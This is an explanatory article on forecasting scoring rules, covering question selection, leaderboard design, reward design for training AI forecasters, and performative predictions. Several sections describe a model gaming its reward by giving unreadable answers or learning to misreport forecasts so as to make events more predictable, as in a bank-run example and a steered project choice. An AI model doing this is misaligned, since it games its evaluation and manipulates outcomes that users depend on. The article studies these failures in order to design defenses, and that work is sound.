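A strictly proper rule makes honesty the best strategy on each question a forecaster answers, but the forecaster can still gain by choosing which ones to answer. Suppose two forecasters have the same accurate beliefs about twenty events, ten with a 50% chance of happening and ten with a 95% chance. One answers all twenty honestly and expects an average binary Brier score of 0.149. The other answers only the ten near-certain questions, just as honestly, and expects a better score of 0.0475.

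Sempere and Lawsen calculated which questions a forecaster with a given average Brier score should avoid. If the average is p(1 − p), any question with a probability between p and 1 − p will worsen it in expectation, even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly. For an average of 0.149, that range is 18% to 82%. A forecast between 39% and 61% worsens this average whatever happens, because even the better outcome scores above 0.149. Skipping these questions improves the average, which widens the range to avoid. At an average of 0.0475, the range is 5% to 95%, and a forecaster who kept going would end up answering only the question they were surest about.

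### What a blank answer earns

Skipping a question works like an extra answer with its own score. A forecaster gains by skipping whenever that score is better than the expected score of an honest forecast.

| Scoring system | Effect of skipping | When an honest answer pays | Strategy it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | Average stays the same | When it should beat the forecaster's own average | Answer only near-certain questions |
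| Average score relative to the crowd | Average stays the same | When the expected lead over the crowd exceeds the forecaster's average lead | Answer only where the crowd is badly wrong |
| Total score relative to the crowd | Adds zero | When the forecaster expects to beat the crowd | Look for the crowd's mistakes |
| Older Metaculus points | Adds zero | Almost always | Answer as many questions as possible, quickly |
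| Blanks count as 50% | Brier score of 0.25 | Whenever the belief isn't 50% | Answer everything |
| Blanks get the worst score | Brier score of 1 | Always | Answer everything |

Good Judgment Open ranks people on sets of questions by their Brier score relative to the crowd's, and counts a skipped question as zero. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the site's platform, defended this scoring to Sempere and Lawsen. He said it encourages people to forecast where they can improve the crowd's forecast, and that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem than which questions they chose.

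Sempere replied with the example of whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. The difference between 0% and 3% matters a lot for such an event, but correcting the crowd from 3% to 0% improves the score by only 0.0018 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale. Good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering this question would lower their average lead. Adding up the scores instead of averaging them removes that penalty, although a forecaster with limited time would still look for questions where the crowd is further off. Sempere and others also tried paying more for important questions, which keeps the rule proper if the organizer sets the multipliers in advance.

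*Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* (2023), an essay by a Good Judgment Open user, adds that some crowds are easier to beat than others. Political questions on the site tend to attract weaker forecasters than technical ones do, so someone who answers many political questions can look more skilled than an equally good forecaster who prefers technical ones. The site also shows each user's plain Brier score next to the median score on the same questions and dates. According to the essay, this comparison shows fairly reliably whether someone beats the typical forecaster, but it doesn't reliably show which of two good forecasters is better if they answered different questions.

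Metaculus's older points system had almost the opposite problem, because on many questions a forecaster gained points even if the forecast was as wrong as possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes the objection that someone who spends one second on each of a thousand questions earns more points than someone who spends an hour researching one. The points were still proper, since a bonus for answering doesn't change which answer is best. Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, defended them by arguing that more predictions make the site more useful, and that people who want easy points do best by repeating the existing forecast, which doesn't harm its accuracy. But the ranking partly measured activity. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the community's forecast.

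Metaculus replaced points as its main score in late 2023. Its tournaments now add up each forecaster's Peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero, and square the total to set prizes. Metaculus notes that the squaring encourages people to answer every question. If a forecaster averages 10 Peer points per question and their share of the prize pool is small, answering 100 questions instead of 50 doubles their total and makes their prize about four times as large. However, a forecaster who expects to do worse than the others on a question still gains by skipping it.

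A minimum number of answers doesn't prevent selection if there are many easy questions. For example, Good Judgment Open users needed more than 100 predictions to qualify as superforecasters, but could choose which questions to answer. Requiring forecasters to answer a minimum share of the questions is more effective. In the opening example, a forecaster who must answer 95% of the questions can skip only one, which improves the expected average from 0.149 to 0.143.

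ForecastBench requires 95% coverage and counts missing forecasts as 50%. An honest forecast never has an expected Brier score worse than 0.25, so a forecaster can't improve its expected score by leaving a question blank. If an entrant as accurate as the market price left 5% of the market questions blank, its average Brier score would worsen by about 0.009, half of the superforecasters' lead over the market price.

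Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that good forecasters tend to choose to answer more questions than bad ones, and that using the number of answers improves estimates of their ability. The number of answers would probably help less with AI systems, because a developer can easily have even a poor forecaster answer every question.

### Choosing when to answer

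Forecasters can also select easier questions by waiting. Suppose an event has a 30% chance when a question opens, but only a 1% chance on the last day if it hasn't happened by then. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21 on the first day and 0.01 on the last. If a platform averages a forecaster's scores only over the days when they had an active forecast, they can get an excellent average by forecasting No just before questions close.

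Good Judgment Open multiplies a forecaster's average lead over the crowd by the share of days on which they had a forecast. This rewards forecasters for starting early if they beat the crowd, and for starting late if they do worse than it. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives an example in which two people forecast 25% for an event that happens. The one who forecasts on both days gets a penalty of 0.5, while the one who waits until the second day gets 0.25, despite having more time to gather information. The paper proposes giving the worst possible score for every day without a forecast and weighting later days more heavily. Nobody would then gain by waiting, but a skilled forecaster who joined late would score badly.

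The outcome itself can determine which days count. In an example from Sempere and Lawsen, there is a 10% chance that an event happens after two weeks. If it doesn't, the question stays open for a year and resolves No. Suppose a forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and then, if the event hasn't happened, 0%. If the platform averages the Brier score over the days when the question was actually open, the expected score is

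0.1 · (1 − q)² + 0.9 · (2/52) · q².

The first two weeks make up the whole average after a Yes but only 2/52 of it after a No. The best report for a forecaster who believes 10% is therefore 74%, which lowers the expected score to 0.026, from 0.081 for an honest report. Good Judgment Open's scoring had this flaw. Sempere and Lawsen also consider an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. They say the best report is 99.86%, but their own formula gives about 88%, which is still far above 1%.

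The solution is to divide by the scheduled length of the question, whatever happens. The expected score is then

0.1 · (2/52) · (1 − q)² + 0.9 · (2/52) · q²,

and the best report is 10% again. Metaculus's zero scores after an early resolution have this effect, but they also make the final scores surprisingly small. Someone who forecast 80% from the start would normally get 68 Baseline points for a Yes, but would get only 2.6 if a year-long question resolved after two weeks.

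Sempere and Lawsen found a possible example of the flaw's effect on Good Judgment Open, where the early probabilities that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 seemed too high. They don't think forecasters exaggerated deliberately, and a single question is weak evidence. The company that runs the site told them that it had known about the flaw during the U.S. intelligence agency's tournament and pointed it out, but that the other participants voted against fixing it. The company's private platform for superforecasters uses a proper rule.

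A leaderboard can have a similar problem if it counts only the questions that have resolved so far. Suppose 100 questions ask whether different events will happen within a year, and each event has a 20% chance, spread evenly over the year. After six months, about ten questions will have resolved, all of them Yes. A forecaster who reported 20% throughout would have a Brier score of 0.64, while one who reported 100% would have a perfect score of 0. By the end of the year, their expected scores would be 0.16 and 0.80. Subtracting the market's error wouldn't correct the early ranking, because any forecast above the market price scores better than the market when the answer is Yes.

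Scoring open questions against the crowd's forecast, as ForecastBench used to do with market questions, avoids this problem but rewards agreement with the crowd. The benchmark's dataset questions also avoid the problem, because they resolve on fixed dates.

### Comparing different question sets

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* explains that all entrants in a ForecastBench round get the same questions. But systems released in different years answer different rounds, which can distort comparisons even if no entrant skips a question.

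*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) tested seven language models and found that differences between questions explained 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, while differences between models explained only 0.5%. If two models each answered their own random set of 170 questions, chance differences between the sets would affect the gap in their scores as much as a typical difference in skill. The 0.5% figure is imprecise because there were only seven models. The variation between questions also includes luck, since a surprising outcome worsens the score of every model that gave it a low probability.

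A difficulty-adjusted score is meant to remove this effect by subtracting each question's estimated difficulty from the forecaster's score and adding back the average difficulty. For market questions, ForecastBench uses the market's error as the difficulty estimate. If the estimated difficulties in the opening example were 0.25 for the even-odds questions and 0.0475 for the others, both forecasters would have an adjusted score of 0.149.

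These difficulties are easy to calculate when the true probabilities are known, but in practice they have to be estimated. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score of the systems that answered the question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the median forecast from the previous eleven people. With either method, a question can look harder if weaker forecasters answer it.

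ForecastBench's dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty and the forecasters' skill together, using forecasters who answered more than one set of questions. Suppose system A scores 0.20 in an early round and system C scores 0.11 in a later one, where lower scores are better. System B took part in both rounds and scored 0.22 and 0.12. A beat B by 0.02 and C beat B by 0.01, so the benchmark would estimate that A is slightly better than C, although A's raw score is much worse.

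This calculation assumes that B has the same skill in both rounds. If B's knowledge has become outdated, its worse results will make the later questions look harder and give C too much credit. ForecastBench therefore stops using models to estimate difficulty more than a year after their training data ends. Comparing distant rounds can still require a chain of models. Bastani and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so their comparison depended entirely on other models. The Forecasting Research Institute said of its 2026 parity result that this kind of extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new superforecaster round for that autumn.

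The institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true skill was known. Dominus reports that the difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The correlation was 0.81 for the Peer score, 0.78 for a score that compares the Brier score with a reference forecast, and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. Adjustment should help a lot when question sets differ, provided that real questions and forecasters behave like the simulated ones.

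An entrant who could choose its questions could still improve its adjusted score by selecting those with market prices near 50%. Using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, Dominus found that the average entrant's adjusted score was 0.035 better on questions with prices closest to 50% than on those with prices farthest from it. That difference is twice the superforecasters' overall lead over the market. Among the 90 strongest entries, however, it was only 0.013. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would improve their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the mix doesn't explain their result.

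### Question selection in training

During training, the developer chooses the questions, and this choice affects which errors the model learns to avoid. Suppose a model forecasts 60% for events with a 50% chance and 5% for events with a 1% chance. The first error adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score and the second adds 0.0016. If the training set contains equal numbers of both, the even-odds questions account for 86% of the avoidable loss. If it contains nine rare events for every even-odds question, their share falls to 41%. Doubling the number of questions near a given probability therefore has about the same effect as doubling the scoring rule's weight there.

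Paleka and colleagues warn that a biased mix of questions can also make benchmark results a poor guide to general forecasting ability. A model trained mostly on close elections may not have learned to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk, even if its average score is excellent.

If a developer selects training questions using only information available at the time of the forecast, changing the mix doesn't change the best forecast on any question. Selecting questions by their outcome does change it. Suppose 27% of questions resolve Yes, as in the training set used by Turtel and colleagues, and a developer randomly removes No questions until half of the rest resolve Yes. Among the remaining questions that originally had a 20% chance of a Yes, about 40% will resolve Yes, so a strictly proper reward will train the model to forecast 40% on them.

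Selecting questions can change the share of Yes answers by accident. Turtel and colleagues excluded questions that they couldn't resolve unambiguously. Such a filter could favor Yes questions if news reports show more clearly that an event happened than that it didn't. If the filter removed a tenth of the No questions and no Yes questions, the share of Yes answers would rise from 27% to 29%.

### Penalties for invalid answers

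A model in training can still skip a question by giving an answer that the grader can't read as a probability. Under the negative Brier score, if such an answer earned a reward of 0, it would score better than every forecast except a correct one made with complete certainty.

A penalty of −0.25 for unreadable answers would be enough for an honest, well-calibrated model, because its expected reward is never lower than that. But models often start out overconfident. One that reports 95% for events with an even chance has an expected reward of about −0.45, so it could raise its reward by giving unreadable answers instead of learning to be less confident. A penalty at least as bad as the worst valid score, which is −1 for the Brier reward, prevents this. "Unknown" answers in open-ended forecasting cause a similar problem, but the grader can read those, so they need a different solution.

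Turtel and colleagues set the penalty at −1 for the Brier and beta rewards and 0 for the spherical reward, whose scores for valid forecasts are all positive. Without clipping, the log reward has no lower bound, so a valid forecast could score below any finite penalty. They clipped the forecasts, which limited the worst valid score to about −6.9, and set the penalty at −8.

A large penalty for invalid answers can make training reward readability more than accuracy when the algorithm compares rollouts with their group's average. If seven of eight rollouts have log scores near −0.5 and the other is invalid, the average falls to about −1.4. The seven valid forecasts then get advantages of around +0.9, so training reinforces them all for being readable, and differences in accuracy change the advantages much less. With the Brier reward and valid scores near −0.17, the advantages would be only about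 +0.1. Because invalid answers were rare, Turtel and colleagues didn't expect this difference to affect their comparison much.

Evaluators should also penalize unreadable answers. If a leaderboard leaves them out, a model that fails to give a readable forecast on hard questions gets the same advantage as the forecaster who answered only the ten easy ones.

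## Should the same rule be used for training and for ranking?

Training and ranking need different things from a score because they involve different comparisons. Training compares several forecasts that one model made for the same question. A leaderboard compares different systems over many questions, and the systems may not have answered the same ones.

In training, the reward has to respond to small differences between forecasts. Suppose eight rollouts report probabilities between 60% and 80%, and the reward is one point for being on the right side of 50%. All eight get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. The Brier score gives different forecasts different rewards. According to the guest post on Thinking Machines, this let Mantic train with only eight rollouts per question without having to break ties. The reward should also have little random variation, and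 the algorithm's updates must still favor the honest report.

A leaderboard needs enough precision to separate similar systems. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always reports 70% while another always reports 75%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.0025. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them in much the same way, and the expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 1,300 independent questions. If they answer different questions, each must answer about 55,000.

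Subtracting the squared error of a market price can recover much of this precision. If the price in the example were always 70%, about 1,300 questions each would again be enough. The Alpha Score, introduced by the benchmark *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) and used in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), also measures an agent's edge over the market. Even so, *Foresight Arena* rates the statistical power of its own 50-round evaluation as marginal.

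A leaderboard must also keep entrants from gaining by choosing easy questions, and it should report scores that are easy to read. AI Prophet's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* cites interpretability and robustness as reasons to rank by Brier score, with the log score as an alternative. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that averaging two Brier Indexes, which put Brier scores on a more readable scale, can produce a different ranking from averaging the scores themselves. For example, an entrant with Brier scores of 0.04 on market questions and 0.16 on dataset questions has Indexes of 80 and 60, which average 70. An entrant who scores 0.095 on both has a better average Brier score (0.095 rather than 0.10) but an average Index of only 69.2.

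### What cancels in training

Comparing a forecast with the crowd's is useful on a leaderboard but does nothing in GRPO. Let the reward be S(qᵢ, y) − T, where T is the crowd's score or a difficulty estimate and is the same for every rollout on the question. The group's mean also falls by T, so

[S(qᵢ, y) − T] − [mean(S) − T] = S(qᵢ, y) − mean(S).

Suppose four rollouts report 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, everyone in the crowd reports 75%, and the question resolves Yes. Multiplied by 100, the rollouts' log scores are −51.1, −35.7, −22.3 and −10.5. Their Peer scores are each 28.8 points higher, at −22.3, −6.9, +6.5 and +18.2. Subtracting the group's mean from each set gives the same advantages: −21.2, −5.8, +7.6 and +19.4. Training on Peer scores is therefore equivalent to training on log scores on the same scale.

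The advantage in GRPO is almost a Peer score. Metaculus compares each forecaster with the average of the others, while GRPO compares each rollout with the average of the whole group, including that rollout. With eight rollouts, the advantage is seven eighths of the Peer score that the rollout would get against the other seven.

The cancellation fails if T applies to only some of the rollouts. Suppose a developer rewards valid forecasts with Peer scores and gives unreadable answers a score of zero. In the example, an unreadable answer would score higher than the 60% and 70% forecasts, because both did worse than the crowd.

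Squared totals, ranks and bonuses for winning don't cancel, because they change how the reward depends on the model's own report. The next table shows each report's average advantage when 70% of comparable events happen. The bonus is one point for beating the crowd's 75%. The rank reward gives the four rollouts three, two, one and zero points, from best to worst. The squared total adds the Peer score to 50 points the model has already earned, counts a negative total as zero, and squares the result.

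| Report | Log score × 100 | Peer score | Bonus for beating the crowd | Rank in the group | Squared total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2.9 | +2.9 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +415 |
| 70% | +5.1 | +5.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −247 |
| 80% | +2.3 | +2.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −483 |
| 90% | −10.3 | −10.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +315 |

Only the log and Peer scores favor the honest 70%. The bonus favors 80% and 90% equally, and the rank reward favors 90%. The squared total favors 60% and 90%, the reports farthest from the crowd's forecast. So a prize formula that barely distorts forecasts over hundreds of questions can be a bad reward when applied to each question separately. Giving the reward only at the end of a tournament would reduce the distortion, but the model would then get a single reward for hundreds of forecasts.

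### Why Brier and log rankings can disagree

Suppose two forecasters answer ten questions. The bold one gives the actual outcome a 90% probability on nine questions but only 1% on the tenth. The cautious one gives the actual outcome 65% on all ten.

| Forecaster | Brier score (binary, lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.107 | −0.555 |
| Cautious | 0.123 | −0.431 |
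| Bold, but with 10% on the tenth question | 0.090 | −0.325 |

The bold forecaster wins under the Brier score but loses under the log score. The bold forecaster would have won under both with a forecast of 10% instead of 1% on the tenth question.

Similar reversals occur among AI systems. Ye and colleagues scored forecasters on 797 forecasts about 230 Polymarket events, using both the multi-class Brier score and the difference between each forecaster's log score and the crowd's. The table shows two reversals. BLF is a forecasting system built around a language model.

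| Forecaster | Top choice was right | Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) | Log-score deficit to the crowd (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.9% | 0.663 | 0.530 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with BLF | 45.8% | 0.671 | 0.458 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 45.9% | 0.719 | 0.738 |
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 | 0.727 |

MiniMax-M2.5 picked the right outcome twice as often as the equal-probability forecast, but its log score was slightly worse. A few confident errors could produce this pattern, but we can't tell from the averages whether they did. Among twelve forecasters in the comparison, 9 of the 66 pairs rank in a different order under the two scores. The confidence intervals of these pairs overlap heavily, so testing on more questions might remove some of the reversals.

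### One rule or two

The main argument for using one rule is that training should reward what users value. If users act on small risks but the reward hardly penalizes errors at low probabilities, training will focus on reducing errors that matter less to those users.

The evidence for matching the reward to the ranking is modest. In the repeated runs by Turtel and colleagues, the log reward gave slightly better log scores, but the Brier reward had no such advantage on the Brier score. The Beta(8,8) model also did poorly under its own rule, which suggests that the rule that best describes users' needs may be a poor reward, at least when the developer hasn't tuned the settings for it.

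Mantic trained its model on the Brier score but evaluated it on Metaculus's Baseline score, a rescaled log score. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 points, which is equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69% on a typical question. The trained model slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models in the comparison. A Brier reward can therefore produce a forecaster that does well under a log-based ranking, but Mantic published no scores for a log-trained model, which might have done better or worse.

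The argument for a separate measure is that a model can learn to increase its reward in ways that don't help users. Turtel and colleagues note that this problem is best known in learned reward models, which only estimate what people want. A proper score uses the actual outcome, so a model can't raise it by exploiting errors in such an estimate. The model can still memorize the training questions, but the developer would detect that by testing it on new questions, even with the same scoring rule.

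Ye and colleagues' experiments with GRPO's division show that the choice of second measure matters. The division worsened even the score that the model was trained on, so a developer who checked that score on new questions would have seen the damage without a second proper score, but could have missed it by relying on accuracy.

Accuracy is more useful when the model generates its own answer, as OpenForecaster did, because the Brier score is nearly the same for a low-confidence guess as for "Unknown". For yes-or-no forecasts, using the same proper score for training and ranking is reasonable if the ranking uses new questions. An operator can also publish the other common score and a calibration measure with little extra work, since both use the same forecasts.

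### When a forecast changes the outcome

A model that trains on past questions can't influence the outcomes, because they have already happened. A leaderboard usually scores forecasts of future events, and publishing a forecast can change the event. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how this can happen with prediction markets. People may treat a rising price as informed consensus and act in ways that make the outcome more likely. A high price can also make the outcome less likely, for example if a candidate's supporters stay home because victory looks certain.

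Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. Readers consider the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports q, the probability of a run becomes

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are each self-fulfilling, because publishing one makes it accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues call such reports fixed points and use them as the standard of honesty. The formula gives these expected scores.

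| Report | Probability of a run after publication | Expected Brier score (binary) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best expected score by reporting 100%, which is inaccurate and makes a run very likely. Under the log score, the best report is about 97%. The expected Brier score shows why:

f(q)(1 − f(q)) + (q − f(q))².

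If a forecast can't influence the event, the first part is the same whatever the forecaster reports. If it can, the forecaster can improve the first part by making the event more predictable, even if this makes the forecast somewhat less accurate.

The effect is smaller when the report has less influence on the event. Suppose 80% is the only fixed point, and each percentage point added to the report raises the event's probability by 0.2 points. The best report under the Brier score is then 90%, which makes the probability 82%. The expected score improves only from 0.160 to 0.154. In general, if each point added to the report raises the probability by a points, the best report q differs from the resulting probability by a · (q − 0.5), unless the best report is 0% or 100%. This error is zero only at 50%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found the same exception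 at 50% for strictly proper rules in particular models of influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule can fail in this way, even when there is only one fixed point. For yes-or-no questions with a known limit on the forecast's influence, a designer can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired. But that rule must penalize the same error far more at some probabilities than at others, which could leave a model poorly trained where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every pattern of influence within the limit.

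Some later proposals change what the forecaster reports. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) has the system report a set of probabilities, so that it doesn't have to choose between several self-fulfilling ones. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) consider a separate forecast for each possible response. In their simplified Covid-19 example, a forecast above 50% leads to social distancing, which prevents a surge, while a lower forecast leads to no distancing and a surge. No single forecast can be right, but a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

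Conditional forecasts give forecasters a new way to improve their scores by misreporting. Suppose a manager will choose whichever of two projects looks more likely to succeed, and their real chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the manager chooses the first project and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first project a 20% chance, the manager chooses the second, which is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The first project is never carried out, so the false forecast is never scored.

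Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't generally prevent this kind of manipulation. One of their solutions is to estimate how uncertain the outcome was and remove that uncertainty from the score, so that the score measures only the forecast's inaccuracy. This requires at least two outcomes under each condition that occurs, so it could work for daily traffic forecasts but not for a forecast of a single bank run.

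*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) instead proposes having two or more forecasters compete, with each one's score reduced by the average score of the others, as in a Peer score. A more predictable outcome improves everyone's score, so no forecaster gains an advantage by steering the manager toward it. The manager believes the most optimistic forecast for each project. If one forecaster understates the better project's chances, another can report honestly, get that project chosen and score better. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

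Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training produced models that influenced the choice of action to make outcomes easier to predict. Their forecasts became less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Training with the relative score avoided both problems.

So the subtraction, which cancels out in training on past questions, can matter once forecasts affect events. In the example with a fixed point of 80%, if a rival reports 80% and doesn't react, the best report under a relative Brier score is 80% instead of 90%. If the rival reports 60%, the best report is about 87%, because pushing the event's probability further from 60% worsens the rival's score. Comparing forecasts with a crowd's works best here when the crowd is already close to the truth.

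The training algorithm also matters if a model learns from its own published forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that directly adjusting each forecast toward the observed outcome leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, reinforce forecasts that scored well, even if they scored well by changing the outcome. In the bank-run example, a model that published each sampled forecast and learned from the result could drift toward forecasting 100%.

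Training only on past questions removes this feedback during training, but Hudson warns that a model might still learn to choose whichever report has the best expected score, and start influencing events once it can. Developers can also reintroduce the feedback by choosing between versions of a model by their scores on live questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which proposes a design for an AI that only makes predictions, rules out selecting versions by their errors after deployment. Under this rule, a developer can still enter a live leaderboard, but can't use the results to decide which version to keep.
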